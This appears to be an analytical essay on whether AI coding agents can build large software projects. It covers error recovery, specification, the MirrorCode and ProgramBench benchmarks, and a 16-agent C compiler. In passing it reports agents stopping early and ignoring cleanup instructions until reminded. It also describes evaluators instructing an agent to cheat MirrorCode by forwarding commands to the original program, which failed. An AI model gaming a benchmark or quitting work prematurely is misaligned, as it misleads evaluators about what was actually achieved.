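Testing and repair could substitute for judgement because an agent that makes more errors can make up for it by catching more of them. An agent that errs in 5% of steps but catches 98% of its errors leaves errors in 0.1% of steps, the same as one that errs in 1% and catches 90%. But METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where reliability is critical or results are hard to check. To complete a 500-step task with 98% reliability, an agent with a 1% error rate would have to catch about 99.6% of its errors.

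People often use the calculation that assumes no repairs to argue that long tasks are hopeless for language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same calculation implies small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps, a length that grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 690. Catching and repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect, even if the agent is no more accurate at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces and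 correcting errors at each one, though few software projects can be split so neatly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They gave the models the full plan, so the models could fail only in carrying it out. When they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models did no better. But models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, which suggests it may be minor for current agents.

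The error rate may also depend on the length of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did these steps less accurately in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect in one model and about half in the other. An agent that errs in 1% of steps on a short task may therefore err in more than 1% of steps on a 500-step task.

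Another assumption is that repairs are harmless and permanent. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after a real error and gave some of them instructions for repairing it. In one set of tasks, open-weight models with instructions corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them. These tasks involved calling tools, not writing software. A programming agent that reruns its whole test suite after each change would probably notice an undone repair if a test covered it.

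The formula also assumes that the agent catches errors immediately or not at all. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a slightly more realistic model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 60% survive. They conclude that survival over long runs depends mainly on how readily the agent detects errors and recovers from them, which again supports the iteration view's focus on finding and fixing errors.

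More fundamentally, agents may not fail mostly through random slips. Greenblatt notes that a 50% success rate usually means an agent can do some tasks and not others, rather than that it succeeds at each task half the time. Zhao reports other researchers' finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent that fails the same task on every attempt probably lacks something the task requires, and more rounds of the same loop may not supply it.

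### Whether recovery makes time horizons grow faster than exponentially

The time horizons METR measures have grown roughly exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Greenblatt argues that error recovery should eventually make each doubling easier than the one before. An agent that is general enough can "just keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes", so no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so growth would have to become faster than exponential for agents to get there. Greenblatt believes it already has for easy-to-verify tasks that need no new ideas, because agents need less general ability to recover from mistakes that are easy to spot.

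By the formula in the previous section, the 50% length is roughly inversely proportional to the share of errors that the agent misses. If that share halves every six months, the length doubles every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the share instead falls by two percentage points every six months, from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the length rises from about 690 steps to 870, 1,160, 1,730 and 3,470, and the next drop, to zero, removes the limit. Error recovery is compatible with both patterns, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect the second.

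An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, objects that the missed share will never reach zero. As long as an agent has any chance of making an error it cannot recover from, it will eventually make one, so its time horizon is finite. This is correct but matters little for software, because no project is infinitely long and a horizon of a few hundred years would be enough.

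The essay's more troublesome point is that the long tasks in METR's collection are also harder than the short ones. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour task is to write special code that makes a trading tool 30 times faster. Recovering from mistakes helps with length but does not provide the skill to find a difficult solution.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another LessWrong post, calls the argument from infinity somewhat circular, since it could equally show that current methods will never reach superintelligence. The author is more sympathetic to the simpler argument that an AI able to do any week of real work could probably do a year of it by chaining weeks together. However, while companies can often predict from a week's trial how well a person will do a job, AI systems that pass such trials still cannot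 do most of those jobs.

Existing data do not settle how well agents recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The newer agents still struggled without clear feedback. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Ord took this as a sign that failing any part of a task meant failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering.

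In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton's model has a parameter k, which is 1 if the risk of failure is constant and lower if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Zhao has since proved that such success curves cannot show whether risk falls within a task, so these estimates do not establish that agents recover from their mistakes. If some tasks are easier than others, the easy ones make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. Success then declines more slowly than expected, even if the agent's risk stays constant or rises during every task.

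A horizon of months may also not mean that any one person must work on the project for months. In the discussion below Greenblatt's post, one commenter suggested asking how long each person would have to stay if there were always newcomers to take over. To copy an existing program, a newcomer could pick a failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing code and leave. The commenter thought a few days each might be enough, so the true horizon might be days rather than months. Greenblatt largely agreed, and added that the scaffold used in the trials mostly split tasks this way.

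This is a problem for forecasts based on horizons, but it supports the iteration view. If a crowd of people who never understood the whole program could build it, building it did not require the kind of understanding that Naur considered essential. However, the commenter also expected, as Naur would have, that such a crowd would make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and leave code that was hard to maintain.

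### What happened in Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt wrote a scaffold that coordinates many agents, and gave it two software projects that would take people an estimated 3 to 30 person-years. Writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures to use and how to set up the work took one to two hours, and much of the guidance was reusable. Greenblatt estimates that the agents then did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other program was fairly impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

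These estimates imply that the agents did between 1% and a third of a full project. That is a lot for two hours of human effort, but far less than a finished product that would take a team several years. The code quality was low, though Greenblatt later found methods that would probably have made most of it acceptable.

The agents often set poor priorities and tended to stop before trying the harder improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered, tell them to keep going, and ask them to clean up their code, which the original instructions already included. Because the agents kept iterating, these bad choices "aren't catastrophic", which is the post's most direct support for the iteration view.

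However, some of the correction came from a person. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice per day of work would help a great deal, because the agents' mistakes are often obvious even to someone who knows little about the project. Such mistakes had survived the loop, so the tests evidently missed them.

Greenblatt also tried a research task whose results were easy to check: improving an AI system that experts had already optimised. The agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were bad at finding ideas and choosing among them. On small safety research projects, they could handle pieces that would take a person from a day to a few weeks. Greenblatt often made up for their poor judgement by having them work much more thoroughly, "effectively doing more low value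 work". Iteration did replace some judgement in these projects, but it required a lot of extra labour, which is practical when labour is cheap and each experiment costs little.

Greenblatt made all the estimates of time and quality and did not name the two software projects, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Greenblatt also cites work by others that supports the same general picture, such as a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

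### The limits that Greenblatt concedes

According to Greenblatt, the loop helps less when a task depends on clever new ideas, because many small changes may never add up to one. Greenblatt also considers it poorly suited to software built around difficult algorithms and to distributed systems, in which several computers work together. In a distributed system, for instance, two computers may each sell the last seat on a flight because their messages crossed. The fault may appear once in a million sales, and fixing it may mean changing how every part of the system communicates. Developers have to understand all of such a program before they can improve any part of it.

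Repeated coding and testing also loses much of its advantage when each check takes a lot of time or computing power. An agent can run a small test suite thousands of times, but if each check means training a large AI model, it can run only a few experiments, and choosing them well takes judgement.

Greenblatt's most important concession here is that agents have "quite bad" taste and judgement in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. This may be because models acquire judgement either from their initial training on text, where progress may be two to three times slower than in AI overall, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field. Judgement does not seem to carry over well from one field to another. In Greenblatt's experience, poor judgement about software is often the main obstacle when a task is loosely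 specified, and it seems to be a major obstacle to code quality even when the specification is complete.

Other programmers' accounts are similar. Willison describes how Lalit Maganti used an agent to build tools for the database program SQLite, a project Maganti had put off for eight years because it meant working through more than 400 grammar rules. The agent handled this tedious work well and soon produced a working prototype, but Maganti threw it away and started again because it had no coherent overall design. Maganti thinks code has a right answer "at least at a local level", since it either passes its tests or does not, but that design has no right answer.

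The agent's ability to reorganise the code later made this worse, because it led Maganti to keep postponing important decisions. Meanwhile, the disorganised code made it harder to think clearly. Mario Zechner, who wrote a widely used agent framework, warns that agents produce code so quickly that small mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices. Repeated coding and testing may therefore remove the errors that the tests can detect while quickly adding others.

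### What the view must show to answer the generality view

Supporters of the generality view argue that some choices have no test. To answer them, supporters of the iteration view have to show that agents can turn people's intentions into checks themselves. If they are right, agents should succeed more often as their budgets grow and their tests improve, even if their judgement stays the same.

Much of what a customer wants can be written as tests. For the request to let subscribers pause, an agent could test that nobody pays during a pause and that charges restart on the right date. To choose between a third status and a pair of dates, which looks harder, an agent could build both versions, add family plans to each, and count how much breaks. No human team would spend that much effort on such a small decision, but it might cost an agent only a few dollars. But somebody would first have to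 guess that the company will want family plans.

Even in established projects, good tests do not capture everything that developers want. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to score agents' fixes to real open-source programs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared these scores with the opinions of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. METR warned against taking benchmark scores at face value, but suggested that agents might do better with human feedback or a better setup.

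When an agent writes its own tests, a misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. An agent that forgets that paused customers need a way to resume will probably not test whether they can, and without that test, more rounds of coding and testing won't catch the error. Suppose one error in five is of this kind. Over 500 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each step, an agent that caught all the rest would succeed only 0.998^500, or about 37%, of the time. Separate agents with separate test suites would raise this figure only if they misread the request in different ways.

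Agents do seem to recover much less well when no test fails. In the experiments by Dokme and colleagues, 12 models took over tasks such as telephone customer support just after an agent had made a mistake. Often nothing signalled the mistake. For example, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line got a message that the action had succeeded. The best model fully recovered in only 16% of cases without help, and in 27% with instructions for the repair. These figures are not directly comparable with the catch rates in the table above, because a full recovery also required finishing the task and, in some settings, telling the customer about the error, and because some errors were impossible to fix. Still, a 90% catch rate would be an optimistic assumption for errors that no test reveals.

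Evidence of an error helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study covered only failures, so it excluded any run in which agents recovered and went on to succeed. A failing test is also much harder to overlook than a contradictory sentence in a long record, which is one reason to write tests.

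Supporters can reply that what counts as checkable changes as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published experiment, and scored their attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Some work that seems to have no test today may look that way because agents' attempts are still poor.

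But the researcher could write the 14 requirements because the experiment already existed. A new product has no such reference, and as Brooks argued, customers often learn what they want only by trying a version of it. The loop can include the customer as a check on what the product should do, but a customer may have the patience for only ten drafts, while an agent can run a test suite ten thousand times. With so few rounds, each draft has to be a good guess at what the customer wants, and making good guesses takes the judgement that repeated coding and testing was supposed to replace.

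## The view that only part of the work requires general intelligence

Supporters of the two-part view think each of the other two views is right about part of the work. Turning a specification into code is a very large problem, but it is bounded because the specification determines when the work is finished. Deciding what the specification should say has no such end point, and supporters think this part needs general intelligence, which only people have for now. This would explain why an agent could quickly rewrite JSONata, whose existing tests served as a specification, while Maganti had to throw away a first prototype.

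### Balzer's division of automatic programming

Robert Balzer, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposed an early version of this division. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, described a system that would work in four phases:

1. Problem acquisition: the system learns from the user what the problem is and how the user's field works.
2. Process transformation: it turns the problem into a procedure, still in the terms of the field, and drops whatever is irrelevant.
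3. Model verification: the user checks that this is the procedure they wanted.
4. Automatic coding: the system chooses data structures and produces an efficient program.

The last phase would need almost no knowledge of the user's field, only information about how often different inputs would occur. Balzer thought a machine might choose data structures better than people do, without being more intelligent, because it could try more possibilities. This applies the iteration view to coding alone. He also expected that testing would still be needed even if the coding phase never made a mistake, since the earlier phases might have misunderstood the user.

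Balzer (1985) wrote in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* that, besides an automatic compiler, automatic programming needs a way to acquire the specification, a way to check that it is the intended one, and an interactive way to translate it into something a compiler can handle. A later commentary, *Automatic Programming, Specification, and Implementation*, summarises this as a specification problem first and a code generation problem second. Even a better code generator would produce the wrong program from a wrong specification.

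Balzer hoped to automate much of the specification phases too, and in 1973 he thought that programs already understood ordinary language well enough for this. He did not claim that these phases needed general intelligence. Supporters of the two-part view add a claim about intelligence to his division, so they need their own arguments for it.

### Why specification might be the harder part

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, argue from the scope of software engineering, which runs from working out what problem to solve to retiring the finished system. They rely on a distinction, due to the software researcher Michael Jackson, between the machine and the world. A requirement concerns the world, while a specification concerns only the machine. The two connect like this:

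specification met + assumptions about the world true → requirement met

If an assumption is false, the program can meet its specification and still fail. In 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft overran a runway, killing two people. Its software controlled when the pilots could reverse the engines' thrust, and relied partly on wheel speed to tell whether the plane was on the ground. The wheels slid across the water on the wet runway. Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

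These cases show that specification is difficult and important. But the engineers who made the wrong assumption about the wheels had general intelligence, so general intelligence may not be what is missing. A system that had read every report of a landing on a wet runway might have done better. Kang and Shaw, like Naur, also point to knowledge that exists only in people's heads, such as which designs the developers rejected and why. They expected AI to do well at routine coding, because it could learn from a lot of similar code, and poorly at design, because nobody has written down a comparable body of engineering judgement. That is a reason to expect slow progress, but they go further and doubt that complete automation will ever be possible.

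In *What's Easy Now?* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, divides the work by the quality of feedback. Brooker compares an agent to a simple electronic circuit that feeds an amplifier's output back to its input through a multiplier. The circuit computes square roots, which neither component does alone. An agent similarly places a flawed component, the language model, inside a feedback loop. Brooker therefore expects the availability of accurate feedback to set the long-term limits on what agents can do.

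Brooker contrasts a website with a storage engine such as RocksDB, which saves and retrieves data for other programs. Without feedback, a model gets closer to a usable website than to a usable storage engine. But only people can judge whether a website is easy to use, and they are slow and inconsistent. A storage engine has a fairly simple specification: the commands it accepts, what must never happen to the data, and what must eventually happen. With the right tools, an agent can check all of this without a person. Brooker concludes that online business software will turn out to be "hard" and system software "easy", the reverse of what many people expect.

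This is close to Greenblatt's account of easy-to-verify tasks, but Brooker uses it to predict which industries will change. The prediction depends on someone building the tools. Brooker says agents are still poor at concurrent programs, in which several things happen at once, because mistakes there can corrupt data silently. Storage engines do a lot of concurrent work. He also expects large distributed systems to remain harder for the foreseeable future.

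The programmer Wes McKinney, in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, starts from Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental complexity. He argues that when code takes almost no effort to write, developers and agents add features they would once have rejected as too much work, and each addition makes later changes harder. McKinney found that agents proposed elaborate solutions where simple ones would do, and that they began to struggle as two of his projects approached 100,000 lines of code. Tests do little to prevent this, because they rarely fail when a program does too much. McKinney admits that these problems may seem quaint in two years, and that he may be trying to justify his own continued relevance.

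McKinney and Brooker disagree about which software is safe from automation. McKinney thinks the typical software consulting firm is "completely toast" and that databases and other critical systems will continue to need experts. Brooker expects nearly the opposite in the long run. McKinney judges by how unusual the design problem is, while Brooker judges by how well a machine can check the answer. People who agree that the work has an easy part and a hard part may therefore still disagree about whether a particular project is easy or hard.

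*The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) argues that better coding agents make specifications more important. When a developer runs 50 agents at once, each may resolve an ambiguity in the specification differently. Osmani also warns that tests written after the code are likely to check what the program does instead of what it should do.

This is good practical advice, but it shows only that someone must write a good specification, and an agent could do that. Osmani asserts that the judgement needed to evaluate the results "is not automatable" but gives little argument for this. His essay also describes agents that search a project's history, find who last changed a piece of code, and ask the right person on Slack about the field. An agent that does this is already helping to work out what the specification should say.

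### Whether benchmark scores overstate autonomy

Max Trivedi argued in March 2026 that the features that make a task easy to benchmark also make it easy to train on. The reasoning resembles Wei's. Evaluators and developers who train models by reinforcement learning both want a clear task, an environment that anyone can reproduce, and an automatic score. Models should therefore improve fastest on the kind of work benchmarks contain, even if no developer trains on the benchmark itself, and benchmark scores may overstate how much agents can do on their own.

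Suppose a project has two parts, and evaluators can score only the first. An agent's chance of success rises from 40% to 90% on the first part and stays at 30% on the second. A benchmark of the first part shows a gain of 50 percentage points. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the chance of completing the whole project rises only from 12% to 27%.

Benchmark designers select tasks they can grade objectively, even when they set out to study vague requests. *SWE-Clar* began with 122 jobs from the freelance site Upwork and kept 100. It required jobs that could be reproduced locally and scored with acceptance tests, and it excluded design work that was hard to grade objectively.

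Vaughan (2026), a blogger on coding agents, describes two other benchmarks that fit Trivedi's argument. In *SWE-Interact*, agents that did well on tasks stated in a single message did not reliably do well when a user's requirements developed during the session. In *SWE-Together*, which used 109 real sessions, the number of user corrections an agent needed did not correlate with how well it did alone.

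However, Trivedi's argument does not establish how large the overstatement is. People could also too easily use it to dismiss every good score by claiming that anything a benchmark can measure must belong to the easy part. Workplace evidence is a better check, because employers don't choose projects for being easy to score.

### What tests with vague or scattered requirements found

If the two-part view is right, agents should do badly with a vague request and much better with a full specification. *SWE-Clar* tested this in October 2026 by giving two models the same 100 projects under three conditions. The figures are the share of projects that passed every acceptance test.

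| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information clearly matters a great deal, but the last column also shows that these models failed at least a quarter of the projects even with full requirements. Luna failed 51 projects after asking questions, and it would have passed about half of them with full requirements. The rest seem to be failures of coding, which the two-part view treats as the tractable part. Stronger models may well do better. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the projects after questioning the client, but it was not tested with full requirements.

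*ICAE-Bench* suggests that the form of the information matters too. In one experiment on 50 smaller projects, the researchers attached every available answer to the vague request before the agent started, so it didn't need to ask questions. Four of the six models still did worse than when they had one coherent requirements document. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (74% against 70%) but passed slightly fewer test cases. An agent evidently has to organise what it learns and keep to it through a long job, a skill that doesn't fit neatly under either specification or coding.

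*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) split the information among several people, each with their own agent. The agents had to produce a correct repair and follow the process those people required. Teams struggled where one person's evidence was incomplete, and completing the process was a poor indicator of whether the repair was correct. The process was explicit, though, so the agents did not have to discover unwritten rules.

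The division is least clear in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), which compared what agents had worked out before coding with a validated list of what they needed to know. The agents covered intent and scope best and did worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data, whereas the two-part view might suggest that they would be weakest on what the user wanted. The agent Codex, averaged over six models, covered only 42% of the points about code structure. The gap may be partly due to bug reports usually stating the intent, and an agent can also get a detail right in the code without having mentioned it beforehand.

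A larger problem with using any of these benchmarks to test the view is that, in *SWE-Clar* and *ICAE-Bench*, somebody had already settled the answers. *ICAE-Bench* was built by writing precise requirements for working open-source projects and then hiding parts of those requirements, so a well-aimed question could always recover what was missing. In terms of the subscription example, this tests what a developer "could ask" and mostly leaves out what a developer "must judge". The results are good evidence of how well agents find out other people's decisions, but weak evidence of how well they make new ones.

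### The boundary may move

Supporters of the iteration view can object that the boundary depends on what current agents can do. In 2024 Kang and Shaw wrote that language models could not yet automate validating requirements with the people concerned. Two years later, Luna did far better after questioning a client, although only a simulated one.

Real clients take longer to reveal what they want. *SWE-Clar* found that in the original Upwork conversations, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions might therefore recover most of what is missing. The other 31% came up later, perhaps in some cases because clients had seen a draft.

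Agents could also produce the drafts. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that two apparently opposite methods, specifying a program first and building a prototype first, had both produced good software. They suggested that both succeed because the final implementation is the second time somebody has thought carefully about the problem. If this is correct, an agent that can build a rough version overnight gives the customer a second attempt with very little effort, and the first specification need not be good.

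The boundary between the two parts has moved before. Balzer noted that in the 1950s people used the term "automatic programming" for early compilers, which took over work that programmers had done by hand. Kang and Shaw, like Osmani, tell this history as reassurance, since each time programmers moved on to higher-level work. But it could equally mean that specification will be automated next. If supporters of the two-part view respond to every advance by saying that the real engineering lies in whatever is left, no evidence could count against them. To make the view testable, they have to say in advance which decisions agents will continue to get wrong.

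### The parts may not separate

Supporters of the generality view can object that there is no clear boundary. Barstow thought that programmers needed knowledge of the field while writing the code. Balzer himself made a related objection with William Swartout in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), which argues against completing the specification before starting the implementation.

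What a developer learns while coding can change the specification, as the subscription pause shows. Suppose the manager wants pauses to start on any day, but the developer discovers that the payment provider can suspend charges only from the next billing date. The company must then change the requirement or pay for its own billing code. Or suppose the developer finds an existing routine that emails customers before their cards expire. The routine could also remind them before a pause ends, at almost no extra cost, so the company adds a reminder that nobody had asked for.

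One reply is that an agent can refer each such choice to a person. This works if there are few choices and the agent recognises them. A pause feature might involve five, while a hospital records system might involve thousands, many of which look like minor technical details. An agent that can tell which ones matter to the hospital already has much of the judgement that, on the two-part view, is left to people.

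The two-part view is therefore more plausible if it divides the work by decision rather than by project stage. In this version, agents can take over any decision that can be reliably checked, at whatever stage it arises, and people make the rest. The view still makes different predictions from the other two.

| Question | Generality view | Iteration view | Two-part view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a program can agents build from a full specification? | Size stays limited, because large designs need judgement | Size keeps growing with budget and better tests | Size keeps growing, with little need for human judgement |
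| How often do agents deliver a whole feature or product? | Rarely, even when they meet most requirements | More often as they get more attempts | Often if the request is precise, rarely if it is not |
| What happens when requirements are unstated, scattered or changing? | Agents fail even when they can ask questions | Questions and drafts recover most of the loss | Agents fail until a person settles the specification |
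| Does repeated work correct errors or accumulate them? | Poor design decisions accumulate | Testing and repair keep errors under control | Agents correct errors that the specification covers and accumulate others |
| Do software skill and general ability arrive together? | Yes | No, software comes well before | Coding comes first, and deciding what to build comes with general ability |

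## How large a program agents can build when its behaviour is fully specified

Of the three views, only the generality view predicts that agents will hit a limit on size even with a full specification. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which an existing program serves as the specification. The agent has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original, whose code it can't see. It can run the original whenever it needs to know what the new program should do.

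### How MirrorCode works

The research group Epoch AI and METR released a benchmark of this kind in June 2026. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* covers 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools, interpreters, cryptography and software for biologists. People control all of them by typing commands, and the programs reply with text, which makes it easy to compare a copy with the original. According to Epoch AI, each attempt goes like this:

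1. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example test inputs, and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and cannot use other people's code libraries.
2. It runs the original with whatever inputs it likes and studies the output.
3. It writes its own version in a programming language that the evaluators have chosen. At any point it can run the visible tests and get a score.
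4. When it submits, the evaluators run its program against all the tests, including hidden ones.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The task is solved only if the copy passes every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden. An agent could still cheat by submitting a program that forwards every command to the original, so the evaluators score submissions on a separate system that does not contain the original. As a check, they told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and no attempt succeeded.

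MirrorCode also differs from other software benchmarks in its budget. Epoch notes that many limit each attempt to between $1 and $10 of computing, even for work that would take a person weeks.

### What agents rebuilt

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with the tree diagrams that show how species are related. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times as long as the agent took. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, so gotree still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

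Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes more results from the MirrorCode paper. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt passed every test, and for another four, the best attempt passed more than 99%. The remaining four included the program on which agents did worst, ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. Agents also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that checks whether emails are genuine.

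These counts give credit for any success by any model. The scores for single models are lower, and Epoch has published them in two forms that are not comparable:

| | Paper, June 2026 | Later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the copy | Six, for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Budget for each attempt | 1 billion tokens (short pieces of text), except on large programs | 10 billion tokens |
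| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the paper's scores as 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Claude Fable 5 reportedly scored 64% on the leaderboard in August 2026. The real advance may be larger than eight percentage points, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which every model in the paper rebuilt reliably. But most attempts on the leaderboard can also use ten times as many tokens.

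Accounts of the largest programs seem to conflict. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, while Clark quotes the paper's claim that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files, which has 61,000 lines of code. The most likely explanation is that the paper counts near-perfect copies as successes, as Epoch does with gotree. If so, agents can almost completely copy a program this size but still tend to miss a few details. The Decoder reports that even when models failed, they typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

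Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. One target, qsv_select, has 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders the columns of a table, so most of those lines presumably contribute little to that task.

In the longest run that Epoch describes, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch mentions the run to illustrate the budget and does not say that it succeeded. The run shows that an agent can keep working for weeks, though the leaderboard's limit would have stopped it after seven days.

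A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that the targets are mostly collections of small, standard functions with little overall design, so an agent can split the work into pieces of the size that language models handle well. This is probably fair for gotree, since an agent could add most of its 40 commands one at a time. It is less convincing for pkl, because the parts of a programming language depend on one another. Epoch also points out that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program and cannot translate it piece by piece. The objection still matters because line counts don't measure how much the parts of a program interact, and a 60,000-line program may be much easier to design if they hardly do.

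### The same task with less feedback

MirrorCode's results look more surprising beside those of a similar benchmark from the month before. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, again from the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. No model fully rebuilt any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The same model solved 56% of the tasks in the MirrorCode paper.

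Program size does not explain the difference. The 200 programs include very large ones such as FFmpeg, which processes video, but the median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. The limits on each attempt also explain less than one might expect. Opus 4.7 could run for 6 hours and 1,000 steps, but it stopped after an average of 93 model calls, which cost $3.81.

A more likely reason is that all the tests in *ProgramBench* were hidden. Agents could still compare their copy with the original, but they had to choose what to compare and decide when they had done enough. In MirrorCode, a failing visible test shows the agent that it has not finished. This fits Greenblatt's explanation that agents do much better when they can easily check their own work, and his observation that they tend to stop early. The benchmarks also used different programs and scaffolds, so comparing them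 gives only weak evidence. A better test would be to give the same model the same programs with and without visible tests.

*ProgramBench* also left the structure of each program entirely to the agent. Models tended to put everything in one large file and to write longer functions than the original developers did. The tests checked only the program's behaviour, so this did not lower the models' scores.

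### A C compiler from 16 agents

The C compiler that Greenblatt cites has 100,000 lines, which makes it larger than gotree or pkl. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over two weeks in early 2026. They used nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler can build a working version of Linux, which is mostly written in C, for three families of processor. It can also compile several large databases, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

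No agent was in charge. Each one picked a problem, created a file to mark it as taken, worked on it, merged its changes with the others', and deleted the file. A new session then began with no memory of the last, apart from notes that earlier agents had left in the repository. Carlini reports that agents mostly chose the "next most obvious" problem.

Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, finding good test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added a system that automatically tested each change before accepting it. Carlini says the tests must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

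The most important intervention came when the agents started on Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or a different small program. But Linux either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that was known to work:

1. A test program compiles most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
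2. If the resulting system works, the agents' compiler has handled its selection correctly.
3. If it fails, the test program moves some of the selected files to GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the bug is.

Using GCC turned one huge pass-or-fail test into thousands of small ones, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. This strongly supports the iteration view's claim that good checks can make a large problem manageable. But a person recognised why the agents were stuck and invented the check, so the project does not show that agents could have set up the loop themselves.

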